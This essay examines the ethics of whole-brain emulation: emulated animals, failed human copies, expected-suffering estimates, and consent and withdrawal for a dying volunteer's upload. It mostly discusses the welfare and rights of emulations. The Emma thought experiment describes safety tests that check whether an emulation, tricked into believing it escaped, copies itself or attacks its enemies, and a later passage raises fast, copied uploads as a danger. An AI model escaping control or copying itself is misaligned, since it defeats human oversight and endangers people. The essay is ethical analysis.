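Sandberg's principle, applied literally, is too demanding for people who build crude models. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on about 14,000 graphics processors. Schons says they had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, and gave each neuron far fewer synapses than a real one has. The simulation ran at 1/120th of normal speed, so the five or so minutes of brain activity it covered would have taken about ten hours. If this counts as an emulated human, the principle implies that the team should have treated it as somebody who might object to being switched off. The principle is even harder to apply to the digital sphinx, because it isn't clear whether the "original system" is the worm or the fly.

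One could restrict the principle to models that count as emulations. Brunton and colleagues deny that the sphinx counts as one, because its parts have lost their biological meaning. Schons would require a wiring diagram, some non-neuronal cells and hormone-like signals, accurate neural activity, and connections that change with experience. He says no existing model has all of these, so by his standard the principle would not apply to any current model, including Eon's fly.

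But Schons meant his list as a standard for good brain models, and a model could fall short of it and still feel pain. A mouse emulation that could not form new memories would be a poor copy of a mouse, but its pain might be just as severe. It would be more sensible to increase the precautions gradually. Someone with a crude insect model would only need to avoid simulating injuries without a reason, while a team whose emulated mouse responded to injury much as real mice do would need a full ethical review. This is vaguer than Sandberg's rule, and researchers would have an incentive to call their models crude.

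Sandberg's principle can also mislead a laboratory choosing between real and emulated mice. A real mouse almost certainly feels pain, while an emulated one only might. If the chance were one in two, running the experiment in software would halve the expected pain. But a laboratory that must treat both alike seems to have no moral reason to prefer the software. The principle makes more sense as a guide to treating an emulation that is already running than to deciding whether to use one.

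### Pain that no mouse has felt

The principle may be too weak when an emulation goes wrong. Suppose a scan misses many of the synapses that dampen activity, and a pain signal that would fade in a living mouse keeps circulating. A living mouse in that state might collapse or die, but a program can run for as long as it has power. The emulation would need more care than a healthy mouse does.

Sandberg says in the article on MacSurfer that something like an epileptic seizure in a model would suggest that it is probably not conscious, but also that it is getting closer to something worrying. The point about consciousness is a reasonable inference from real brains, since people usually lose consciousness in a severe seizure. It is less secure for a damaged emulation, which differs from any real brain in ways nobody has studied.

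The damage might also be invisible from outside. Technicians judge a mouse's condition partly by how it stands and moves. Carboncopies points out in its critique of the Eon fly that the body model's built-in stabilisers can turn a noisy, badly timed signal into a normal step. An emulated mouse with a similar body could be in agony and still walk normally. Protecting it would also require monitoring its neural activity and stopping the program when that activity left the range seen in healthy animals.

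### What a healthy emulated mouse would show

Suppose a laboratory emulates a mouse that eats, explores and sleeps normally for a month. Before being encouraged by this, a volunteer who hopes to be uploaded should ask how much of the behaviour came from the emulated brain. The digital sphinx showed that walking alone is poor evidence that the brain is responsible.

A better test would be to teach a mouse a route through a maze, scan its brain, and see whether the emulation can follow the route, because trained leg controllers could not supply that memory. Researchers could also silence the same neurons in the emulation and in living mice and compare the effects. Zanichelli and colleagues want controlled interventions like this second test to become standard. An emulated mouse that passed both tests would be good evidence that the method can capture memories in a mammal's brain.

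The first emulated mice may be unable to take the maze test. Schons expects early emulations to combine data from many animals, so they would not have any one animal's past. Such a mouse might behave perfectly without providing any evidence about whether an individual survives the process, the question that matters most to the volunteer. Even a mouse copied from a single animal couldn't report that its memories seemed strange or that it no longer cared about its offspring, and normal behaviour would not settle whether it felt anything.

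Failures would be more informative than successes. If one emulated mouse in ten had seizures, no responsible clinic would try the method on a person. But a hundred healthy emulated mice would not show that it was safe. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the true failure rate after *n* trials with no failures could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which here is 3 per cent. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 emulations with no failures, and if each came from a different mouse, the laboratory would have to kill 3,000 mice to scan them. Any emulation that failed might also suffer.

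Making uploading safe for the volunteer would therefore mean risking a good deal of animal suffering. People who accept experiments on mice to develop life-saving drugs will probably accept this too, if emulated mice get at least as much protection as real ones. People who think such experiments are wrong have an objection to uploading that the volunteer's consent does not remove.

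## Failed copies on the way to a working human emulation

The first team to emulate a human brain will probably produce many failed copies, which run but are damaged, incomplete or disordered, before it produces one that works. Unlike an emulated mouse, a failed human copy might be able to describe what is happening to it, at least in fragments. If failed copies can suffer, a volunteer who wakes up healthy in a computer will owe this partly to earlier copies that may have suffered.

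### Why the first attempts would probably fail

Modellers have to fill in a great deal that a scan doesn't provide. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) explains that they must decide which features of the brain to represent, work out how those features change over time, and find a value for every parameter. Any value they can't measure has to be fitted, which means adjusting it until the model's activity matches recordings or the model can perform some task. Fitting takes far longer as the number of interacting variables grows.

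The worm showed that modellers need more than a wiring diagram. A researcher quoted in an article from MIT's McGovern Institute wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole organism as it behaves. Nobody can record every neuron in a living person, so a team emulating a human would have to find some of the model's values by running it and seeing what it did.

Small flaws in an emulation can have large effects. When people checked a computer reconstruction of a fruit fly larva's brain by hand, they found signs that it had missed some synapses. Neuroscientists think that synapses store memories, so Linssen and Koene expect the same mistake in a human scan to erase or distort some memories. They compare this to retrograde amnesia, in which a patient loses memories from before an injury. The simulation introduces more errors. A computer advances the model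 in small time steps, and halving the step usually improves accuracy but doubles the computation, so a team short of money may settle for a coarser simulation. Several flaws, each too slight to notice, could add up to a serious one.

Linssen and Koene treat fidelity as a matter of degree, so there is no sharp line between failure and success. One attempt might produce only noise, and another might produce someone recognisable as the volunteer but with no memory of her thirties. In *From Structure to Self*, Koene (2025) names the ethics of discarding imperfect emulations during model selection as a key issue for the field. Model selection means building several versions and keeping the best one, and with ordinary software there is no need to worry about the versions discarded.

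### Emma's millions of years

The most detailed account of what this process might do to an emulation is a thought experiment in Bradley and Saad's *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (2025). The paper is mainly about alignment, the work of giving an artificial system goals that match human values. Bradley and Saad argue that aligning a system that has moral interests would very easily wrong it, and they illustrate this with an emulation called Emma.

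In Bradley and Saad's thought experiment, set in 2080, a company named OpenMind has already emulated flies, mice and rhesus monkeys. To build a human emulation, Emma, it scans the brains of thousands of high-functioning volunteers and sets many of her parameters to their average. The result is barely coherent. Bradley and Saad think it would be a stretch to credit Emma with beliefs or desires, and they leave open whether she is conscious. The engineers keep adjusting her, and after the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, her thinking resembles that of a person who is dreaming or psychotic. By then she plausibly has sensations, emotions and conscious thoughts, but they don't fit together. Making her coherent takes roughly another million years' worth of trial and error.

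Once Emma can think clearly, the company tests whether she is safe. It tricks her into believing that she has escaped and watches whether she copies herself or tries to exterminate her enemies. If she does either, it erases her memory, adjusts her and repeats the test. It also puts her through betrayal and bereavement to check that her goals survive them. This stage lasts about ten million subjective years (years as Emma experiences them) but just under two calendar years. The company then tests many copies of her together for about ten billion more subjective years before selling her to the public.

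Bradley and Saad invented these figures and do not offer the story as a forecast. They accept that most real emulations might be destroyed before they go through everything Emma does. To fit ten million years of experience into two years, OpenMind might run 5,000 copies at once, each a thousand times faster than a brain. That speed is far beyond present technology. Bradley and Saad mention a supercomputer simulation of a human-sized cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, that ran 600 times slower than the activity it modelled.

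Emma is a composite of the people OpenMind scanned, not an upload of any one of them, and none of them expects to wake up as her. A few employees hope the technology will eventually allow uploading, but in the story this would take a large leap beyond anything in prospect.

An upload of one person might need far less correction than Emma, because the scan records a brain that worked, whereas Emma starts from an average of thousands of brains that has never worked. But OpenMind accepts any coherent mind, while a clinic that uploads a patient needs one with her memories and character. Each adjustment that makes the emulation calmer or clearer might also make it less like her, and after a destructive scan there would be no living brain to compare it with.

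### Which of the ten wrongs an upload would risk

Bradley and Saad find ten ways OpenMind plausibly wrongs Emma. Some depend on what the company wants her for, so they may not apply to a clinic trying to upload one willing patient.

| Wrong | What OpenMind does to Emma | Would the clinic risk it? |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Makes her for its own purposes, foreseeing the harm | Yes, if a failed copy is a new person |
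| Destruction | Deletes copies of her wholesale | Yes, if it deletes its failures |
| Infliction of suffering | Causes pain, confusion and grief | Yes |
| Deception | Makes her believe she has been released | Only if staff hide the truth |
| Brainwashing | Erases unwelcome beliefs and goals | Not deliberately, though repairs might alter her values |
| Surveillance | Reads her thoughts without telling her | It would have to monitor her, but could say so |
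| Exploitation | Rents out her unpaid labour | No |
| Confinement | Keeps her in secure virtual worlds | Perhaps briefly, as a hospital does |
| Stunting | Limits her abilities to keep her safe | No |
| Disenfranchisement | Gives her no vote, property or contracts | That depends on the law |

The last seven come mostly from training Emma and selling her. The clinic is trying to preserve its patient's existing values, so it has no reason to give her new ones. It also has no reason to test whether she will file tax returns cheerfully. But all seven would return if the clinic started renting out copies of the patient.

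The first three would be much harder to avoid, because they can arise from the trial and error itself. Bradley and Saad think OpenMind wrongs Emma by creating her, partly because it makes her as a tool, while good parents plan to love their child for the child's own sake. The clinic has a kinder motive, but it starts up the twentieth failed copy for the patient's benefit, not the copy's.

OpenMind might call deleting Emma self-defence, since an emulation with bad values could be dangerous. Bradley and Saad reply that many of the deletions happen while she is incoherent and threatens nobody, and that a company can hardly plead self-defence against a danger it chose to create. The excuse would be even weaker for the clinic, because a confused copy of a retired schoolteacher isn't a threat to anyone.

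They also set what they call a moral meta-challenge, which is to show that the list omits no serious wrongs. Emma might undergo alien harms, forms of suffering that humans cannot have or even imagine. This worry seems especially reasonable for failed copies, because their brains would be in states that no living brain has been in, while a working upload would be a much more familiar kind of mind.

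### How the failures add up

How much failed copies would experience depends on numbers that nobody knows, so these figures are only illustrative. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the expected number of failures before the first success is (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is 99 if *p* is 1 per cent. If each failed run lasts one hour and the computer runs a thousand times faster than a brain, each failed copy lives through 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Together, the 99 copies live through about 11 years.

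That is an average, and a team would have about a one in twenty chance of failing 298 times or more. The total also depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Chance of success | Length of each failed run on the clock | Speed compared with a brain | Expected failures | Total subjective time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 hour | 1,000 times faster | 99 | about 11 years |
| 10% | 1 hour | 1,000 times faster | 9 | about 1 year |
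| 0.1% | 1 hour | 1,000 times faster | 999 | about 114 years |
| 1% | 1 minute | 1,000 times faster | 99 | about 10 weeks |
| 1% | 1 hour | same speed | 99 | about 4 days |
| 1% | 1 hour | 600 times slower | 99 | about 10 minutes |

When the chance of success is small, making it ten times smaller makes the total roughly ten times larger. Speed affects the total even more over the range in the table, and the team can choose the speed. Nobody needs to run an untested emulation a thousand times faster than a brain, although a company paying engineers by the hour would have a financial reason to.

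The assumption that attempts are independent is probably too pessimistic, because engineers learn from their failures. If the chance of success were 1 per cent on the first attempt, 2 per cent on the second, 3 per cent on the third and so on, they should expect about 11 failures, compared with 99 if it stayed at 1 per cent. But this assumes that they can tell what went wrong, and they might not be able to if they copied a brain without understanding it.

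It also matters a lot whether the failures happen only while the method is being developed or with every patient. If they happen only during development, a million later patients could benefit from the same 11 bad years. If every new brain needs its own fitting, with 99 failures each time, a million patients would mean about 11 million bad subjective years, slightly more than OpenMind spends testing Emma before it first lets customers use her. Linssen and Koene's account suggests that each person would need at least some fitting. Better automatic fitting might therefore reduce suffering more than any rule about how to treat the failures.

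Not all of this time would be suffering, and perhaps none of it would be. Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to give Emma at least an even chance of being conscious and having moral interests. They think it unreasonable to give less than a 1 per cent chance that her interests are comparable to an ordinary human's, and argue that even a 1 per cent chance would require a justification. They compare her to a patient in a coma who is probably conscious. It would be wrong to put such a patient into a state that would harm her if she were conscious, even if she later turned out not to be.

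The argument from a 1 per cent chance of consciousness is stronger for Emma than for a small uploading project. One per cent of ten million years is 100,000 years, which is an enormous expected harm. One per cent of 11 years is about six weeks, which some people would accept to save a life. But a clinic that hoped to succeed couldn't plausibly use such a low figure for its later failures, because a nearly correct copy would be nearly as likely to be conscious as a successful one.

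### Whether a failed copy could complain

Bradley and Saad imagine OpenMind arguing in its defence that Emma's life is good for her on balance, and that since safety testing was necessary, the realistic alternative was not to create her. The company could strengthen this defence by giving her a great deal of pleasure to make up for the harm. This generalises what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls hedonic offsetting.

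The claim that life is good on balance does little to justify creating a copy that spends six weeks in terror before somebody deletes it. To make that copy's life good on balance, the clinic would have to make up for the terror, perhaps by running the copy for another six weeks in a state of bliss. This assumes that the engineers could produce bliss in a brain they had failed to repair.

Bradley and Saad's first reply to offsetting is practical. Many people might accept a farmer giving a cow a happy life and then killing her painlessly, but most cows don't get such a life because most shoppers prefer cheaper meat. The same market forces would apply to emulations. Giving every failed copy a pleasant life would raise an uploading clinic's costs, and patients comparing clinics' prices would never meet the copies.

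Bradley and Saad also think that offsetting a harm generally fails to remove the wrong, even when someone actually provides the offsetting benefit. They quote Schwitzgebel, who points out that he couldn't justify punching a colleague in the nose by mentioning that he had once supported her pay rise. He might compensate her afterwards, but he would still have wronged her. Bradley and Saad admit that a simple utilitarian, who counts an act as wronging Emma only if it causes her more suffering than happiness, would disagree, but they regard this as a reason to reject simple utilitarianism.

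Their last reply, the most damaging to a clinic, is that even if pleasure can make up for pain within one life, it can't do so across lives. If a thief steals from one person and gives a generous present to a stranger, the victim is no better off. Likewise, the happiness of the hundredth copy does nothing for the 99 before it, and a better life for later versions of Emma doesn't make up for what OpenMind did to the earlier ones.

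People who judge outcomes by adding up happiness and suffering, whoever has them, would reject that reply too. They might accept the failed copies living through 11 bad years if the upload went on to enjoy 40 good ones, at least if the bad hours were no worse than the good ones were good. But if the chance of success were 0.1 per cent, the failed copies would live through 114 bad years, which these people couldn't accept. So they too would rule out some attempts, although they would never treat the failed copies as having a complaint of their own.

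Uploading allows an answer that OpenMind doesn't have. According to Bradley and Saad, the many versions of Emma are distinct people, but every copy in the clinic comes from the same patient. If all the copies are her, she both suffers and benefits, as in a painful operation that a drug makes her forget.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a patient who suffers from such an operation is well later, whereas the failed copy has no recovery of its own to look forward to during its six weeks. The next attempt starts again from the scan, so nothing the failed copy feels or learns continues into the upload. This difference remains even on a theory of identity that counts the failed copy and the upload as the same person.

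The clinic might argue instead that nobody can have harmed a failed copy, because it would not otherwise have existed. This argument raises what philosophers call the non-identity problem. In Derek Parfit's famous example, a fourteen-year-old girl decides to have a child now and gives him a bad start in life. If she had waited, she would have given her child a better start, but it would have been a different child, from a different egg and sperm. Most people think she should have waited, even though waiting would not have been better for her son. A failed copy seems to be in the same position, since it exists only because the clinic made that attempt with those settings.

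This defence can't cover the worst cases. The girl's son presumably has a life worth living, but a copy that knows only agony would have lost nothing if the clinic had never run it. It is also doubtful that an act wrongs someone only if it leaves them worse off. Bradley and Saad cite the philosophers James Woodward, Elizabeth Harman and Seana Shiffrin, who have argued against this assumption. Woodward imagines an airline that refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes and everyone on board dies, so the refusal left him better off, but the airline still wronged him.

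Another difficulty arises only with uploading. The non-identity defence requires the failed copy to be a new person who would not otherwise have existed. But then a perfect copy made in the same way would presumably be a new person too, and the clinic couldn't claim to be saving its patient. If the failed copy is the patient, the clinic can say that she survived, but it must admit that it hurt someone who already existed. Its best argument would then be the one surgeons use when an operation goes badly, that the patient knew the risk and agreed to it. Whether anyone could agree to this particular risk is also a difficult question.

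The clinic could also argue that stopping would be worse, either because patients would die or because a less scrupulous competitor would succeed first. Bradley and Saad are sceptical of both kinds of argument. People normally require a very strong justification for harming some individuals to help others, and the perpetrators of many historical atrocities defended them in this way. The appeal to competitors is also partly self-fulfilling, because each company that acts on it makes the race worse. Saving a dying patient is a much more sympathetic reason than protecting OpenMind's market share, but doctors are not allowed to torment one person without consent in order to cure another.

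### Stopping a run early

Most of these arguments would not matter if the clinic could stop each failed run before the copy suffered, but this is difficult when the copy runs fast. A copy running at a thousand times the speed of a brain would live through more than three days in the five minutes an engineer might take to notice a problem and switch off the program. At the speed of the cerebellum simulation, it would live through half a second in that time.

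Running an emulation slowly is therefore an easy way to protect against faults that show up at once, such as a seizure, but it doesn't work for faults that take days to develop. To check that an emulation could sleep, wake and remember the previous week, researchers would have to run it for a subjective week, which would take about eleven and a half years at that speed. Linssen and Koene want to judge emulations partly by how well they perform a comprehensive range of skills, and somebody has to be awake to take those tests.

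Software could monitor the emulation's neural activity and automatically stop the emulation whenever the activity resembled human pain. Bradley and Saad doubt that this would work for Emma. For much of her training, her states are well outside the normal human range, so neuroscientists might not know which were painful. Bradley and Saad add that OpenMind has an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering rather than the suffering itself. Disabling her pain centre might reduce the danger but would probably damage her in other ways. With virtual pain relief, as in mice, the engineers may not know which circuits to silence.

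Monitoring should work better for an upload than for Emma. The clinic could use the same safeguard as for emulated mice, pausing a copy if its activity left the healthy range, which would be set from recordings of the patient's own brain. The clinic wouldn't have to know what any strange activity felt like. A strict limit would also pause some healthy copies that were surprised to find themselves in a computer, but the clinic should probably accept these false alarms, since pausing a healthy emulation for an afternoon does it little harm.

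Researchers don't yet seem to think in these terms. Bradley and Saad mention Jung and colleagues, who used a supercomputer in 2024 to simulate the brain networks involved in Parkinson's disease and remarked in passing that virtual interventions, unlike experiments on people, had no limitations. This is very likely true of their model, but it would be dangerous to assume the same of a nearly complete human brain.

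### Deleting, storing and repairing

After stopping a failed copy, the clinic has to decide what to do with it. Sandberg told Live Science that flawed early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations "we have a duty to take care of", and that researchers might not be ethically permitted to switch them off. He was unsure whether researchers could store these emulations while trying to make a better version.

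A copy that was incoherent from the start, and never had a belief or a wish, seems to lose little if the clinic deletes it. If it was in pain, deletion is probably a mercy. Bradley and Saad consider this the most promising defence of the deletions in Emma's case, since continuing to exist might be worse for her than being destroyed. But they point out that OpenMind can't use it in a general defence, because a company that says its emulations are better off deleted concedes that it has treated them terribly.

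The hardest cases are the copies that almost worked. A copy that has lost ten years of memories but can talk, and asks what happened to her, is as much a person as a human patient with amnesia. No hospital would kill such a patient because her family wanted someone who remembered more. But developers following ordinary model selection would delete the copy and try again, and the family would be paying them for the best result.

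According to Sandberg, an emulation that is destroyed and then restored from a backup has undergone only a partial death, because it loses just the memories formed since the backup. A failed copy that has run for an hour of its own time has formed very few memories, and nearly everything it might want to preserve is also in the scan, so the upload will have it if the next attempt works. This is a fairly good reason to delete a copy in its first subjective hour if it has no wish to go on. The reason is much weaker after six weeks, and it does not apply if every later attempt fails. It also depends on regarding a later copy as a continuation of the deleted one, which is even more controversial when the clinic deletes a healthy copy.

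Storage avoids an irreversible choice, and a paused emulation presumably feels nothing. Bradley and Saad are unenthusiastic about keeping backups of Emma. They ask how the company would decide when to make one and what would stop somebody from eventually deleting them all, and they argue that backups reduce wrongful destruction only by increasing wrongful creation. The last point has less force here, because the clinic would be keeping a copy it had already made instead of making another. The question about eventual deletion still applies fully, since if the clinic went bankrupt, a landlord who wanted the room back might get rid of the disk that held the damaged people.

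Repairing a damaged copy would be better than storing it, whenever repair is possible. If the engineers find the missing synapses and restore them, the copy that suffered is also the one that recovers, so Bradley and Saad's objection that benefits don't transfer across lives would no longer apply. The clinic might still have wronged the copy by hurting it. Replacing the copy with a fresh attempt from the scan might be quicker and give the family the same result, but it would leave the damaged copy with nothing. An engineer who had to rewrite most of the copy's connections, though, would in effect be replacing it.

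Storing or caring for failed copies costs money, and a damaged copy could not insist that anyone spend it. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, argues that concerns about the vulnerability of emulated minds are more a matter of institutional design than of individual ethics. That seems right for failed copies, since even a decent engineer may have no budget to keep them running. A regulator could require a clinic to set aside, before its first attempt, enough money to store or look after every copy that might fail. If a clinic had 99 failures for each successful upload, and half of them were stable enough to live with care, it would have about fifty dependants per success. Few clinics could afford that, so most would have to wait until their methods failed much less often.

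## The first human volunteer and the limits of consent

Suppose a clinic has emulated mice and monkeys, its failures have become rare, and it is ready to upload a person. The volunteer is Ruth, a retired teacher of 61 with a cancer that will kill her in about six months. The clinic will destructively scan her brain and then start one upload.

Ruth's consent looks like the clearest difference between uploading her and building a new mind, because nobody can ask a new mind beforehand whether it wants to exist. Chomanski emphasizes this point in *Sims and Vulnerability*. Adults often put their lives in other people's hands, as airline passengers do, and this is acceptable partly because they choose to. Building an emulation makes it even more dependent on others, without giving it a choice. Ruth has agreed to this dependence. But it is uncertain whether the emulation would be Ruth, and even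 if it were, her consent to being uploaded wouldn't entitle anyone to keep her in the machine.

The best-known rules for research on people are the Nuremberg Code, which American judges set out in 1947 when they convicted Nazi doctors, and the Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association adopted in 1964 and last revised in 2024. In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Yana Feygin, Kelly Morris and Roman Yampolskiy think that uploading clearly falls under the Declaration, and that research on the resulting emulation arguably does too, because the emulation would be identifiable human data. That is an odd reason to protect the emulation, since data can't refuse a test. If the emulation may be conscious, the clinic should treat it as a second participant.

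### What the clinic could tell her

Under the Declaration, researchers must tell participants about the aims and methods of a study, its likely benefits and risks, and their right to withdraw. The clinic could tell Ruth how the animals fared, how many failed copies to expect, who owns the computer and what will happen if the money runs out. It could also describe the virtual life it is offering. Alan Jasanoff, a neuroscientist quoted by MIT's McGovern Institute, asks what would give such a life satisfaction or purpose. For Ruth, that would depend partly on practical matters, such as whether she had visitors and something to do.

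The clinic could not tell the volunteer whether the upload would be conscious or whether it would be her. In his 2014 paper on the ethics of brain emulations, Sandberg compares volunteering for a destructive scan while alive to assisted suicide with an unknown probability of "failure", where failure means that the volunteer survives.

People can consent to an unknown risk if somebody tells them it is unknown. Feygin and colleagues mention xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal tissue into people. Its first recipients also faced many unknowns, but a transplant team finds out whether its patient lived. A healthy upload would not prove that Ruth had survived, so the second volunteer would know no more than she did about whether people survive uploading. A dying adult can reasonably accept that risk, provided the clinic doesn't advertise uploading as a cure.

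Feygin and colleagues also warn that the emulation and the staff who work on it would have access to a volunteer's secrets and to much of what her relatives have told her. They suggest extending informed consent to close relations. If this meant giving each relative a veto, an estranged husband could stop Ruth from trying to save her life. A ban on reading the emulation's memories without its permission would protect him nearly as well.

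*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies or brains for possible revival, raises the further risk that the mind might run on an operating system controlled by someone who doesn't have its best interests at heart. The survey report notes that this might be more worrying for people who think the emulation would be them. If Ruth is one of them, she has more reason to read the contract carefully.

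She would also need time to think. NASA put its early astronauts through a year of training with about 570 hours of classes, and Feygin and colleagues want something similar for volunteers, partly so that doubtful ones can drop out. The finalists would live with one another and the research team for as long as the project could afford. Ruth doesn't have a year to spare, and living with people who would be disappointed if she left might make leaving harder.

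Feygin and colleagues recognise this kind of pressure elsewhere, since they bar researchers and their families from volunteering. The Nuremberg Code is more open to researchers volunteering. It forbids experiments that researchers have reason to expect will kill or disable someone, "except, perhaps," when the experimenting physicians are also subjects. The bar on staff seems wiser for uploading, because an engineer who has worked on it for twenty years may badly want to believe it works.

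### Choosing someone others could live with

Feygin and colleagues want the first volunteer to be between 21 and 65, friendly, charitable, satisfied with life and not much interested in power. They exclude anyone with a serious brain injury, a conviction for violent crime or one of several psychiatric diagnoses, including schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. If nobody has developed other controls, they also want the volunteer to be an experienced AI researcher who understands the dangers. They are this strict because they think emulation will inevitably lead to superintelligence, and they compare the choice to deciding what sort of god to have.

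"Inevitably" is too strong. They expect an upload to have a perfect memory, but a faithful emulation of Ruth would still forget where she had left her glasses. The more plausible danger comes from speed and copying, which whoever runs the computer can allow or prevent. A thousand copies of an angry person, each thinking a thousand times faster than a brain, could do great harm without being any wiser than the original.

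An upload has one advantage over a newly designed machine, because people already know its character. Ruth has behaved decently for 61 years, but with one body and very little power, and a small error in the emulation might change her temper.

The selection criteria are also poorly suited to a destructive scan. Feygin and colleagues plan to support the donor for the rest of her life, so they must expect her to survive the scan. If the scan destroys the brain, their ideal candidate, happy and in her mental prime, has the most to lose. A man with early dementia might have a stronger reason to hurry than Ruth, but she could pass most of their tests and he could not. Excluding him from the first trial makes scientific sense, because the clinic couldn't easily tell a scanning error from a symptom of his disease. Excluding everyone with bipolar disorder as a danger to others is harder to justify,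 because a diagnosis is poor evidence of what a particular person would do.

No volunteer can consent on her neighbours' behalf. Xenotransplantation also puts other people at risk, because an animal virus might spread from the patient. American guidelines therefore ask recipients to accept lifelong monitoring, and Feygin and colleagues want the same for uploads. The clinic could also run Ruth's upload at ordinary speed, forbid copying and restrict its internet access. Those limits seem fair for a trial period, but keeping them for ever would amount to confining someone for what she might do. Justifying that would take much better evidence than the fact that she is software.

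The danger to others is therefore as much an objection to uploading a mind into such a machine as to building one. The volunteer's character may reduce the risk, but her consent does nothing to justify imposing it on anyone else.

### Whether the gamble is good enough

The Declaration of Helsinki requires more than the volunteer's consent. The importance of the research must outweigh the risks and burdens to participants, and an ethics committee must approve the study before it begins.

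Suppose a successful upload would give Ruth twenty good years, and the scan would take the six months she has left. If she cares only about her expected years of good life, she breaks even when the chance of success is 0.5/20, or 2.5 per cent. Success means that the emulation works, is conscious and is her. If the chances of these three were one in two, one in two and one in four, each given the ones before, the overall chance would be about 6 per cent.

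If there is also a one in five chance that she wakes up damaged and lives through two years, each as bad as one of her good years would be good, the break-even point rises to 4.5 per cent, still below 6. A healthy woman of the same age with 25 years ahead of her would lose from the exchange even if success were certain.

These numbers are invented, and a committee would have trouble defending any others, but they show why a dying volunteer is easier to justify than a healthy one. The calculation depends on counting the upload's good years as Ruth's. If the upload is someone else, Ruth loses six months and gains nothing, while that other person takes the risk of waking up damaged.

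The Nuremberg Code's rule against experiments likely to kill is also hard to apply to a destructive scan. The scan would destroy Ruth's body, but people dispute whether that would kill *her*. A committee that applied the rule strictly would have to refuse. A committee that made an exception for dying patients would be treating uploading as a last-resort therapy, and should then ask whether Ruth had tried the other treatments.

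Under both codes, researchers should stop a study that becomes too harmful. In a drug trial, they can stop giving the drug. But if the clinic ended its experiment by deleting the upload, it might cause the death that the rule is meant to prevent. The clinic should instead set rules for when to pause the upload and when to cancel further scans. For instance, it might pause the upload after a seizure and scan nobody else until independent monitors had found the cause. A pause would need a review date, or the upload might stay on a disk indefinitely because nobody had decided what to do next.

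### Whether her signature binds the upload

Feygin and colleagues ask whether an emulation would be legally responsible for fulfilling a contract "that it had no part in signing". If the upload is Ruth, she did sign it, and she is like a patient waking up after an operation she agreed to the day before. But a consent form binds her much less than an ordinary contract would. The Declaration lets participants withdraw at any time without reprisal, so her signature allowed the clinic to start but does not entitle it to continue if she withdraws. Even in employment, British and American courts will not normally force people to do the work they promised, though they may award damages.

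If the upload is someone other than Ruth, it remembers signing the form but never did, and it owes the clinic nothing. So the clinic cannot hold the upload to the form, whether or not the upload is Ruth. Identity matters more to whether anyone had the authority to start the procedure. Ruth could accept the risks for her later self, but if the upload is a new person, she could at most decide for it as parents decide for a child.

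The entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt tries both approaches in IEET's *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically* (2011), which discusses "mindclones", conscious software versions of particular people. She proposes that an ethics committee consent on the mindclone's behalf, as parents can consent to experimental treatment for a newborn, provided it cares more about the mindclone than about the success of the experiment. Engineers would first build the power to reason, then add feelings that nobody yet experiences, then the person's memories, and finally connect them all with a "consciousness bridge". The committee would at first approve only a little consciousness for a short time, and would allow more as the results came in. If something went wrong, the engineers would put the mindclone to sleep.

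The comparison with parents is weaker than it looks. A sick newborn already exists, so treatment can be in her interests, but a new mind has no interest in being started before it exists. A committee can still judge whether that mind would probably have a good life and refuse permission if not. This is a useful safeguard, but the committee's permission does not amount to consent from the mind itself.

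Rothblatt's stages also suit a mind assembled from separate parts. In an emulation of Ruth's brain, reasoning, feeling and memory depend on many of the same circuits, so switching on a small part might create the kind of damaged mind the committee was supposed to prevent.

Rothblatt's other argument is that a mindclone and its original are the same person, so the original's request is enough. She compares it to someone authorising twenty-two operations on her own face. She concludes that ethics favours introducing mindclones sooner than "bemans", her word for software minds that don't continue anyone. This advantage, which Ruth's case also seemed to have over building a new mind, depends entirely on the claim that there is only one person. If the original survived the scan, she would not feel her upload's pain, whereas a surgical patient feels the pain she agreed to.

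### The upload wants to stop

Suppose that on the third day the upload says it has had enough. If it means only that it is tired of memory tests, the clinic should stop them. But if it wants to leave the study, it can't go home as a participant in a drug trial could, because it runs on the clinic's computer. It has no real right to withdraw if the clinic can respond by switching it off, so the clinic must promise before the scan to keep running it whether or not it cooperates. Feygin and colleagues ask whether it would be ethical to terminate an emulation that stopped working because it no longer saw the value of the project. If the emulation is a research participant, terminating it for that reason would be unethical.

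If the upload asks the clinic to delete it, the closest comparison is a patient who asks doctors to turn off a ventilator. Doctors in many countries must respect that request if the patient understands it. But someone who has just woken up without her usual body may be in a panic that will pass, so a waiting period would be sensible. It would have to be short by the upload's clock. If the upload ran a thousand times faster than a brain, a committee that took a week to reply would keep it waiting for 19 years. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, which reports a talk by Sandberg, mentions "time-rate rights", such as a right to live at the same speed as everybody else. The clinic could also offer to pause the upload until the committee had met.

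Feygin and colleagues worry about the opposite case, in which a surviving donor regrets the upload but ethical rules forbid her to turn it off. Those rules would be right. Until the clinic starts running the upload, the donor can ask for the scan to be destroyed, but afterwards the decision to stop belongs to the upload.

A destructive scan complicates this, because months may pass between the scan and the upload's start, and during that time neither Ruth nor the upload can object. Before the scan, she should name somebody who can cancel the start if, say, another company buys the clinic.

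### The upload cannot decide

The upload might instead recognise Ruth's daughter and hum a tune, but be unable to follow a question. In the talk that Gizmodo covered, Sandberg said that an emulation might have rights but be unable to express its wishes.

The Declaration of Helsinki covers human patients in this condition. A legal representative must consent for them, and researchers may include them only if the research is likely to benefit them. There is a narrow exception for low-risk research that would help others like them and cannot be done with people able to consent. The clinic could therefore try to repair the upload but could not use it to test risky software for the next patient. Researchers must also respect a refusal from someone who cannot give full consent, so if the upload turned away whenever a test began, the tests should stop.

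Ruth might have left an advance directive, written instructions for how doctors should treat her if she can no longer decide. Sandberg's 2014 paper suggests that people could write directives for their emulations. A directive would have no force over a healthy upload, which could speak for itself, but it might help with a damaged one.

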